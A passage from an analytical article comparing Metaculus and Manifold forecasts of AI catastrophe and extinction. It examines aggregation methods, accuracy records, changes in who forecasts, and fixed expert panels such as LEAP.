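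Multiplying medians can also create a contradiction that nobody holds. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whom is perfectly consistent.

| Forecaster | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance that AI is the cause | Own estimate for AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Second | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 40% | 50% | 9% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 20%, more than double the group's median for the product. So if the product of several aggregates differs from a direct forecast, that isn't evidence that different people answered the questions.

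A better test compares two questions where one event includes the other. If the same people answer both questions with the same recency weights, and each gives the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader one, the median for the narrower event can't be higher either. If it is higher, the crowds differ, the weights differ, or some people have contradicted themselves.

The public record has at least two probable failures of this test. On 4 March 2024, according to Arepo and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts gave about a 48% chance that humans would develop general AI by 2100 and that it would kill more than 95% of people. On the same day, its forecasts gave a 36% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100. An AI could kill 95% of humanity after 2100, or slowly enough to avoid a 10% fall in any five years, but these cases seem far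 too unlikely to explain the gap of 12 percentage points. People who answer detailed questions about AI killing nearly everyone are probably more worried about it than those who answer a general question about population.

The other failure is much smaller. In October 2025, forecasters on will_aldred's question gave a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after general AI arrived, while those on the extinction question gave a 1% chance of extinction before 2100. If Metaculus is right about arrival dates, those five years will almost certainly end before 2100. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 75% chance that general AI would arrive by mid-2041, which would imply at least a 1.5% chance of extinction by mid-2046 if the 2% applied whatever the arrival date. The first question had 142 forecasters and the second about 1,800. By October 2026 the first question's forecast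 was also 1%, so this contradiction may have disappeared.

A third comparison is harder to judge. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast, based on 76 forecasters, was a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. This is consistent with a 1% chance of extinction from all causes only if at least half of those near-total collapses leave survivors in 2100. That is possible, but few people who expect an AI to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity would also expect a few thousand to survive.

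Scoring may add to these gaps, because forecasters have less incentive to enter low numbers on near-extinction questions, where some people would survive to be scored. Differences in who forecasts and in their incentives would both make the extinction forecast lower than forecasts on similar questions, and the published aggregates can't separate the two effects.

### The data that would settle it

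No public analysis appears to have tracked individual forecasts through any of these episodes, and the public data feed doesn't contain enough information to do so. For each question, christian lists the feed's contents, which include the aggregates, the number of forecasters and the total number of forecasts.

These totals would still allow a rough check on whether a shift came from newcomers. Each newcomer adds one forecaster and at least one forecast. If a question gains 70 forecasters and 75 forecasts in a month, existing forecasters can have made at most five of those forecasts, so a shift in the aggregate must come mostly from new people. If it gains 70 forecasters and 400 forecasts, the other 330 could be updates by existing forecasters, newcomers or both.

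Before the 2024 rewrite, the feed included an unweighted Community Prediction as well as the recency-weighted one. Anyone who saved old copies of both could compare them to see whether a shift came from a broad movement or from a few recent forecasts with large weights. The comparison wouldn't distinguish new members from existing members who had just updated their forecasts.

Measuring how much newcomers contributed to a shift requires a record of every forecast on the question, with an anonymous code for the member, the time, the full forecast, and whether the member was revising, reaffirming or withdrawing. It also requires the date each member joined the site, to distinguish experienced members who are new to the question from people who are new to the site. For the track-record aggregate, it would also require each member's weight on each day.

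With these records, an analyst could choose a date such as 29 November 2022 and recalculate the aggregate over the following year in two ways. One version would exclude everyone who first forecast after that date. The other would include them but hold earlier forecasters' predictions at their values on that date, keeping the original times to preserve the recency weights. If the first version moved as far as the published aggregate, earlier forecasters changed their answers, but if only the second did, newcomers caused the shift.

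The two versions may not add up to the published change, because medians aren't additive. Old members may also have revised only because newcomers had moved the published forecast. If old members typically revised before the newcomers arrived, they can't have been following the newcomers. Metaculus already has the forecast histories that would show this order, because it needs them to calculate scores.

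## Metaculus and Manifold compared on accuracy and on AI extinction

Outsiders can't see individual forecasts on Metaculus, but they can compare its numbers with Manifold's. Metaculus has usually been somewhat more accurate on questions that have resolved. On AI extinction, the two sites' forecasts are inconsistent with each other. In the latest available readings, Metaculus gives a 1% chance of human extinction from any cause before 2100, while Manifold gives a 14% chance of extinction from AI alone by then.

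### Questions that have resolved

David Glidden's MetaculusBot account on Manifold copied questions from Metaculus. Bosse (2023), in *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, found 64 of these copies that had resolved Yes or No. He kept only the period when both versions were open and calculated each site's Brier score, averaged over time. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

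Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus scored better on 48 of the 64 questions. For scale, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.08 if all their answers were 9% or 91%, and about 0.11 if they were all 12% or 88%.

Bosse calculated that the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was at most about 1 in 7,500. But he treated the questions as independent, and many were about the war in Ukraine, where one event could decide several questions. Glidden said he had picked the questions by personal preference, mostly on effective altruism topics and Ukraine. All of them began on Metaculus, so they suited its members' interests. Bosse disclosed that he worked for Metaculus.

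The Metaculus versions had many more forecasters on average. One commenter thought some of the Manifold copies probably had fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. Bosse guessed that Metaculus would still lead if the crowds were the same size, but said this was only intuition. His result is therefore better evidence about Manifold markets with little trading than about busy ones.

Metaculus also beat Manifold in Astral Codex Ten's contest for 2023, which, according to the blog's *Who Predicted 2023?*, had about 3,300 entrants. A Manifold user then opened a market on whether Manifold would beat Metaculus in the 2024 contest.

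In the largest comparison, from 2025, wasabipesto's *Calibration City* matched 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and graded equivalent markets against each other. No site won on every topic. Kalshi led overall by a few percent, and Metaculus did best on science. Manifold co-founder Austin Chen, who had donated to the project, said he was "slightly peeved" by Manifold's low ranking. A smaller project described in Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* had matched 43 questions across three sites, but its team was still fixing data errors and wasn't ready to report results.

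These comparisons provide little evidence about how accurate either site's forecasts for 2100 are. Manifold launched in December 2021, so Bosse's questions can't have run on both sites for more than about 16 months. Ryan Kidd, another donor to wasabipesto's project, worried that short, closed markets might not represent the long-range AI questions he cared about most, and wasabipesto agreed that past accuracy might not carry over to those questions.

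Even the outcome in 2100 would barely test the two extinction forecasts. If we treat 1% and 14% as forecasts of the same event, they imply survival chances of 99% and 86%. Someone who began with even odds between them and then saw humanity survive would be only about 54% confident that the lower forecast was better.

### Accuracy further from resolution

*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) analysed the site's record. In the discussion below the post, Grilo gave Brier scores at fixed times before resolution. The table gives these scores for the Community Prediction and the old Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by track record.

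| Time before resolution | All questions | Community | Metaculus | AI questions | Community | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
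| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0 | no data | no data |

The evidence on AI covers 46 questions at resolution, but only one question three years before resolution. On that question, the Community Prediction was off by 54 percentage points and the Metaculus Prediction by 8, a difference that could easily be luck.

The 13 AI questions with forecasts a year ahead are a little more informative. On these, the Community Prediction did no better than a constant forecast of 50%, while the Metaculus Prediction had less than half as much error. The two aggregates were much closer in accuracy across all questions. The choice of whose forecasts to count therefore seems to matter more on AI than on most subjects. Of the two, Metaculus still publishes only the Community Prediction, which has the worse record on AI.

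Each row of the table covers a different set of questions, because a question that was open for two months can't have a forecast from a year before it resolved. Grilo found that longer-running questions resolve Yes less often, which makes a good score easier to get. If only 10% of questions resolve Yes, forecasting 10% on each scores 0.09. The similar scores at one month and three years therefore don't show that forecasting three years ahead is almost as easy as forecasting one month ahead.

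niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, dealt with this by comparing forecasts on the same question. Later forecasts were generally more accurate, both on Metaculus and on PredictionBook, another site for hobbyists. When niplav pooled all the questions, the correlation between error and time to resolution almost vanished, at 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can forecast before they do no better than guessing. For Metaculus the answers ranged from less than a day to about 5 × 10²⁰ years, depending on the method. Nobody can extrapolate from that to 2100, and niplav knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead.

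### Metaculus's record on AI

Grilo had also reported that the Community Prediction scored 0.237 on AI questions when averaged over each question's lifetime, which he called close to random. Metaculus staff Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred replied that he had covered only a small subset of the AI questions. They included four categories of AI question instead of one, which gave them 64 resolved yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. On these, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

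Whether 0.207 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. On an event whose true chance is between 30% and 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects to score worse than that. The staff simulated outcomes in which each question resolved Yes with the probability the crowd had given it, and the crowd scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. With so few questions, the staff couldn't rule out that the crowd was perfectly calibrated, but they didn't claim that it was.

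The crowd did better on 88 questions about dates and quantities, where the staff measured accuracy with a version of the Brier score for forecasts spread over a range. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over every possible answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports that AI forecasts scored 0.160, against 0.248 for a low-information guess, and that this advantage is smaller than the one forecasters have on the average subject.

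So near-term forecasts on AI have been more accurate than guessing, by a margin that depends on which questions and which aggregate forecast are counted. The review included questions on AI laws, company strategies and export bans, and it cautions that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

Resolved questions are also an unusual sample of long-range questions. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that six of the seven resolved questions about dates had resolved earlier than forecasters expected. This is weak evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, because another 34 date questions were still open, and any late events still to come would be among them. The problem is more extreme for catastrophe questions, which can resolve early only if the catastrophe happens.

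*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis, reported that prices were too high by about 8 percentage points on average three days after a market opened, and by 1 point three days before it resolved. For markets that lasted a year, early prices predicted outcomes almost no better than the overall rate at which such markets resolve Yes. If the same upward bias applied to AI extinction, the 14% estimate would be too high.

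But the analysis left out markets that ended within a week of opening, and nobody can know in advance which markets will do so. Markets often end early because the event has happened, so leaving them out would by itself make early prices look too high. The sample also contained 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved Yes, and these probably account for a good part of the bias. The author decided to withdraw the post after a reader pointed out the problem with the filters.

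### 1% and 14%

To be consistent, someone who gives extinction by AI a 14% chance must give extinction from any cause at least a 14% chance. The table shows the two headline figures beside the closest related ones. The readings come from different dates between late 2024 and mid-2026.

| Event | Source of the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause before 2100 | Metaculus median | 1% |
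| AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | Metaculus median, later reading | 2% |
| The same event | Metaculus mean, earlier reading | 19.1% |
| AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of people | Product of Metaculus medians | 2.6% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | Manifold price | 5% |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold price | 14% |

The conflict is greater in Manifold's 2030 market, which had 1,105 traders and gave a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a few years. That is five times the chance Metaculus gave to extinction from any cause in the rest of the century.

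Differences in wording can explain only a little of the gap. Some Manifold traders may take "wipe out" to include disasters with survivors, but even the Metaculus figure for AI killing at least 95% of people is less than a fifth of Manifold's 14%.

**The difference between a median and a market price** can explain far more. The same 44 people on Metaculus produced both a median of 1% and the 19.1% mean in the table. will_aldred's question also had a median of 1%, and its mean was 13.2%. Manifold's 14% lies between the two means.

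In the simple betting model from earlier, a market price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If Manifold's traders held the same spread of beliefs as these Metaculus forecasters, a price of about 14% would be plausible. Metaculus could therefore publish 1% and Manifold 14% even if their users held the same opinions and reported them equally honestly.

Other forecasts of AI extinction are just as lopsided. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* covers 163 estimates from a forecasting tournament on existential risk. The median annual risk of extinction from AI was 0.0129% and the mean was 0.120%, about nine times the median. If the annual risk stayed constant from 2023 to 2100, the total risk would be about 1% at the median and 9% at the mean.

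This explanation has three weaknesses. A few joke answers of 99% can raise a mean substantially, and joking requires spending mana on Manifold but is free on Metaculus. The model also depends on people betting according to their beliefs, which many won't do on a question that resolves in 2100. Finally, both Metaculus means come from small crowds. A reader could estimate the mean of a much larger crowd from the histogram of forecasts on the page for jzima's extinction question. A mean near 10% would suggest that the choice of aggregate explains most of the gap, while a mean near 2% would suggest another cause.

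Opportunity cost explains why nobody closes the gap, since betting No in the 2100 market earns so little. It also deters traders in the 2030 market, despite the nearer deadline. With four years to go, a trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and who can't collect after extinction, should buy and hold No only if the Yes price is above about 18%. The 2030 market's Yes price is 5%, so that trader stays out. But opportunity cost doesn't explain why the 2100 market's price settled at 14%.

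One-sided payoffs lower the forecasts on both sites. They can widen the gap between the sites only if they lower forecasts more on Metaculus, where forecasters can enter a low number without staking anything, than on Manifold, where betting No ties up mana.

Two Manifold markets on AI wiping out humanity before 2030 give some idea of how much the payoffs might matter. At one point, an ordinary market stood at 5%, while one written by Yudkowsky, with the same currency and deadline, stood at 13%. His market was due to be cancelled in 2027 if humanity was still alive, so traders were betting on how the price would move before then, and people on either side could profit. We can't tell from the two prices whether the ordinary market may have been lower because Yes holders could never collect, or because Yudkowsky's readers, who tend to be more worried about AI, were more likely to find his market.

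The two sites may attract different people. Bosse quotes someone on Twitter who thought Metaculus had "a more hardcore user base, because it's less fun", and he found a difference plausible. But neither site publishes its members' general views on AI. If differences in who answers can make related forecasts within Metaculus inconsistent, they might cause larger inconsistencies between the two sites.

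Thin trading is a poor explanation for this market, because Accrue listed 814 traders, far more than the handful who bet on some of the questions in Bosse's study.

The public numbers are enough to set aside wording and thin trading as main causes of the gap between the sites. The difference between a median and a price could explain the whole gap, but the numbers don't show that it does. They also can't separate the effects of different people, opportunity cost and one-sided payoffs, because the sites differ in all three. A simple way to learn more would be to poll the traders in Manifold's 2100 market on what they believe, without any bet. If their average matched the market price of about 14%, the betting incentives would have made little difference to the price. If their median was about 1%, their opinions would look much like those on Metaculus.

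Metaculus's better record comes from short-term questions, and on AI questions a year out its Community Prediction did no better than a constant forecast of 50%. That record therefore doesn't settle which platform's forecast of AI extinction is more accurate. The gap between the two forecasts also doesn't show that Manifold's traders are more worried on average than Metaculus's forecasters.

### When both sites move together

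People sometimes treat a rise on both sites as proof that opinion has really changed, which is sensible if the two crowds are separate. Bosse noted that the two sites' forecasts usually followed similar paths. He wrote that agreement between independent people using different methods should increase our confidence, but that forecasters on one platform might just be copying the other.

At least some people use both sites and carry information between them. *2024 ACX Predictions* records its writer's initial estimate of 20% for one event in the Ukraine war, made before looking at any forecasts. The writer then saw that Manifold had it at 15%, sold until the price fell to 13%, and entered 11% on Metaculus. One person's opinion lowered the numbers on both sites, and the Manifold price helped shape the Metaculus forecast.

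Information also moves from Metaculus to Manifold. In *2023 Prediction Evaluations*, the same writer compared the two sites' forecasts on whether Putin would keep power, judged Metaculus's 90% more accurate, and bought 500 mana of Yes on Manifold. Bosse suggested that an ambitious user could write a bot in a free weekend to make such trades automatically on every question the sites share.

Agreement between Metaculus and Manifold is much weaker evidence if Manifold traders may be copying Metaculus. Suppose the Metaculus forecast has risen, and we think it equally likely that existing members changed their minds or that newcomers caused the rise. If Manifold traders forecast independently, suppose Manifold has an 80% chance of rising in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. Seeing it rise would then make us 80% confident that members had changed their minds. But if there is a 50%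 chance that Manifold traders simply follow Metaculus, Manifold would rise 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, so seeing it rise should increase our confidence only from 50% to 60%.

Agreement between Metaculus and Manifold can be misleading even when forecasters on one site don't copy the other. Alarming news about AI could bring worried newcomers to both sites in the same week. Contests can also bring the same people to both. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest questions, for example, ran on both sites, which gave its readers a reason to visit each.

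The order in which forecasts on the two sites move doesn't reliably show which crowd is copying the other. In Bosse's sample, Metaculus seemed to react faster to news. A commenter replied that busy Manifold markets react within minutes, because the first trader to act makes the profit, while Metaculus usually takes days. If both crowds respond to the same event at different speeds, the slower one will seem to be copying the faster one.

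Forecasts moving together on both sites mainly helps rule out causes that affect only one. Manifold's changes to its loans can't directly move a median on Metaculus, and an influx of contestants on Metaculus can't directly move a price on Manifold. If both numbers move by a similar proportion soon after a public event, with no sign of copying, a rule change on one site is an unlikely explanation, though the mix of forecasters may have changed on both.

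Metaculus and Manifold forecasts of AI extinction have shown little joint movement. Between late 2024 and early 2025, Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%, and the 2100 market that Accrue listed in mid-2026 was at 14%. The Metaculus extinction forecast was 1% in both January and November 2025. Both sites' forecasts were nearly steady but far apart, so any copying between them can't have been strong enough to close the gap.

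## What happens when the same people are asked again

A fixed panel, whose members answer the same questions repeatedly, gives a partial check on whether new forecasters caused a shift on Metaculus, because newcomers can't change the panel's average. If the panel's forecasts moved in the same direction as Metaculus's over the same months, new forecasters aren't needed to explain that direction, though they may still have made the change larger. If the panel's forecasts stayed the same while Metaculus's moved, newcomers become a more likely cause.

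### An expert panel, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three monthly surveys, or waves, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In those three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who have exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the public.

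Each wave has five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves, including writing down their reasons. An expert who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year whatever they forecast, and the institute adds prizes for accuracy. If these terms stayed the same between waves, a change in the answers can't come from a change in incentives either.

The Forecasting Research Institute first repeated a question in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panelists give a probability for each level AI might reach by 2040. The table shows results for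 people who answered both times, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Measure | Wave 1, summer 2025 | Wave 8, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' mean expected level | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters' mean expected level | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public's mean expected level | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Experts who thought level 8 most likely | 38% | 53% |

The experts and superforecasters in this comparison are the same 264 people at both dates, so newcomers did not contribute to the rise. But the experts' mean rose by only a fifth of a level, so the jump from 38% to 53% makes the change look bigger than it was. Someone who gives 34% to level 7 and 33% to level 8 can change their most likely level by moving one percentage point from 7 to 8. Some experts may also have come down to level 8 from level 9.

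The institute also reported that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point. From the context, a point is one level on the scale, not one percentage point of probability. That is a loose definition of staying put, since it includes someone who went from 7.5 to 8.4.

Changes this large in both directions suggest that individual answers are noisy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that LEAP's repeated questions may help to separate genuine updating from noise. If the changes follow a bell curve, the three percentages imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 levels. At least 204 of the 264 must be experts, so chance would typically move the experts' mean by about 0.06. For superforecasters, the typical chance movement is about 0.12. The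 experts' mean rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, so both rises are probably real.

### The panel's catastrophe question

A higher level on the scale doesn't mean a higher risk, because AI that cured most diseases would rank near the top, as would AI that killed most people. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive.

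LEAP asked about catastrophe directly in Wave 9, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Speed of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
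| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This is a single measurement, so it can't show whether anyone has become more worried. The institute asked a similar question in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but to a different group, so comparing the two would bring back the composition problem. LEAP plans to revisit old questions from its second year, so a comparison of the same people's catastrophe forecasts may be possible in 2027.

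The Wave 9 answers show how much the level of a forecast depends on who is asked. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100, even assuming rapid progress. Metaculus forecasters gave 33% to 35% on a very similar question in autumn 2025, without that assumption.

### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

One fixed group has estimated AI risk more than once, though only eight weeks apart. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned participants were all subject experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

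The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Some of the fall in the concerned group's median may also be a selection effect. If the institute chose people partly because their first estimates were unusually high, their later estimates would tend to be lower even without new arguments.

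Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. Near-term events may not bring them together. One of the best questions they found resolves in 2030, and its answer is expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

Because the disagreement is so wide and persistent, a few newcomers can change a crowd's forecast more than weeks of argument can. Suppose a website has 11 sceptics at 0.12% and ten concerned people at 20%. The unweighted median is 0.12%. If two more concerned people join, it rises to 20%.

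The project also took place within the 15 months when Besiroglu's Metaculus estimate of AI catastrophe doubled, yet neither group's estimate came close to doubling. This favours the composition explanation only slightly, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already out by April 2023 and participants may have raised their estimates before the project began. In addition, 22 people chosen for their opposing views don't represent Metaculus members well.

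For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. This also supports the idea that newcomers can lead existing members to revise their forecasts.

### The record of named forecasters

The record of repeated forecasts is longer for arrival dates. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the forecasts of 13 named people alongside those of Metaculus and FutureSearch, a company that makes AI forecasting tools. Each person had published at least two precise forecasts of roughly the same milestone, AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. The chart's author concedes that this definition is a stretch for some of them, and rounded the times when the forecasts were made to four dates between 2023 and April 2026.

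Most of these people moved to earlier dates between 2023 and early 2025, but Besiroglu did not. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, then joined the move to later dates in 2025 and the return to earlier ones in early 2026.

The record probably overstates how many people change their minds, because people who still agree with their old date have less reason to publish again. The 13 also aren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, and Kokotajlo wrote in 2026 that he partly deferred to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who are both on the chart, for one of his assumptions.

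Kokotajlo's forecasts also show that a date can move for other reasons. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

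The AI Futures Project's next report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), again gave slightly earlier dates, but it also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The group had earlier implied that it allowed for slowdowns, although some members had been assuming there would be none. Anyone who had allowed for slowdowns could now publish an earlier date without expecting AI any sooner.

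People sometimes revise their forecasts without any news. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then moved to slightly later dates after thinking more carefully, and wrote, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

### Did Metaculus move with them?

| Same people | Metaculus |
|---|---|
| April to May 2023: sceptics' AI risk 0.10% → 0.12%, concerned group's 25% → 20% | June 2022 to September 2023: chance of AI catastrophe 3.06% → 6.16% |
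| During 2025: several named forecasters moved later, one earlier | During 2025: arrival of general AI moved later |
| Summer 2025 to spring 2026: LEAP experts expected AI to have more impact | Autumn 2025 to June 2026: chance that AI would be the cause of a catastrophe 27% → 25% |
| January to April 2026: all named forecasters who updated moved earlier | June to October 2026: arrival of general AI moved 27 months earlier |

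Named individuals and Metaculus moved their forecast arrival dates in the same direction in both 2025 and 2026, so an influx of new forecasters isn't needed to explain the direction of either shift. The timing in 2026 fits less well. The individuals had moved to earlier dates by April, and the AI Futures Project's dates changed little over the following months, but the clearest recorded shift to earlier dates on Metaculus came between June and late October. Metaculus forecasters may have reacted more slowly, or the June forecast may already have included a previous shift to earlier dates.

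None of this evidence tests explanations for the jump in spring 2022. FutureSearch's record starts around 2023, and LEAP started in 2025. The AI Futures Project has charted its authors' own forecasts back to 2021, but a few colleagues who work on the subject full-time can't represent the 284 people who had answered the Metaculus question before the jump.

The level of the forecast also depends heavily on who gives it. In Wave 8, the median LEAP expert expected artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100, while the forecast on Metaculus's harder question was February 2033 in June 2026. The definitions differ, and LEAP panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that it existed, which could be later than when they would say so themselves. Such questions are easy to misreport, and comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing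 LEAP* describe an error over one that led the institute to revise its report and the announcement. Despite the different definitions, the 17-year gap suggests that a large influx of people like LEAP's experts would push the Metaculus date later, even if all of them had recently moved their own forecasts earlier.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are also a poor substitute for estimates of its risk. In the 2023 project, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But their final estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150.

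For any one person, forecasts of AI progress and AI risk should still be linked. Someone might agree with LEAP's median expert about the risk under slow and rapid progress, and think these are the only possibilities. If they doubled their chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would rise by less than half, from 3.6% to 5.2%.

### Who joins and who stays

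A fixed panel has no newcomers between waves, but its makeup still depends on how its first members were chosen and which of them leave. About 7% of the 4,013 experts on the institute's lists completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, broadly defined to include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, compared with 14% of the institute's original target group. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of the target group but only 8% of respondents.

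Reweighting the answers to match the target group made no meaningful difference to the results of the first three waves, which covered AI progress, science and adoption. But ties to effective altruism might matter much more on a question about catastrophe. Metaculus also draws many members from effective altruism, so if both groups become more worried, they may be responding to the same writers and friends.

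Dropout causes a different problem. Expert completions fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. Matching each person's two answers keeps dropout from changing the average directly, but the people who left might have revised differently from those who stayed.

Dropout is unlikely to explain LEAP's rise in expected impact. The 264 people who answered both waves, about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters on the early panel, raised their forecasts by an average of about 0.24 levels. The other 135 would have had to lower theirs by nearly half a level on average to cancel that out.

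Dropout was much higher in an earlier survey of AI researchers. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues invited all 352 respondents to a 2016 survey to answer again in 2019. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to usable earlier answers.

| Group | Even chance of human-level AI by, asked in 2016 | Asked in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed that year, mostly different people | 2058 | 2060 |
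| The same 49 people | 2062 | 2076 |

People who answered twice revised their date by 14 years, while the date for the full groups stayed stable. The 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers asked new respondents about a slightly different definition of human-level AI. If the shift was real, the change in who responded may have hidden it, whereas the usual worry is that newcomers make it look as if forecasters have changed their minds.

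The people who replied in 2019 were also less likely to have taken their first degree in Asia: 14% had, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. Among the newly surveyed researchers, people with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI about 49% sooner than those with degrees from North America. The remaining panel may therefore have left out many of the people who expected it soonest.

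### When answering changes the answers

Taking part in a survey can change what people believe. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, studied a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that people can take up to 12 times. Respondents' forecasts of inflation over the next year were 2.6 percentage points lower in their twelfth survey than in their first. Nearly half of that fall came immediately after the first survey.

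To rule out dropout as the cause, the researchers followed only people who completed all 12 surveys, compared each person with their own earlier answers, and allowed for changes in the economy over time. They found similar effects among people who skipped surveys or took part in fewer than six. Consumers usually overestimate inflation, and the likely explanation is that being asked about it led them to look for information or notice it in the news.

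In the same survey, newcomers reacted differently from repeat respondents to an alarming event. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, new respondents forecast inflation of 11.5% on average, while people who had answered before forecast 2.4%. The overall average was only 3.6% because few respondents were new. If half the respondents had been new, the average would have been about 7%. Metaculus has no fixed limit on the share of newcomers, and it gives extra weight to the most recent forecasts.

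Learning of this kind probably doesn't explain most of the rise in LEAP. Kim and Binder found smaller effects among better-informed people and when more time passed between surveys. LEAP's experts already knew the subject, and nine months passed before they saw the question again. The public's forecasts also moved least, though they should have moved most if answering surveys had caused the rise.

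LEAP's superforecasters may have learned from its experts, though. The institute publishes results, so panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's. The gap between the two groups' mean levels fell from 0.36 to 0.17, which is consistent with superforecasters moving towards the experts. The experts' mean also rose, so superforecasters copying experts can't account for the whole change.

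The New York survey adds about 150 new people each month, which lets researchers compare new and experienced respondents who have seen the same news. LEAP could make a similar comparison by asking its catastrophe question again to the people who answered in 2026, and also to experts from the same lists who have never taken part. If the two groups gave similar answers, repeated questioning would be an unlikely cause of any change since 2026.

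## Experiments that change how forecasters are paid

Researchers can test the effect of incentives by asking similar people the same question at the same time and paying them differently. Several studies have compared payments this way, nearly always on questions that resolved within hours or weeks.

### Real money and play money

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two sites where people traded on American football. TradeSports used real money and NewsFutures used play money. For 208 games over 14 weeks in 2003, they treated each site's last price before noon on game day as a probability.

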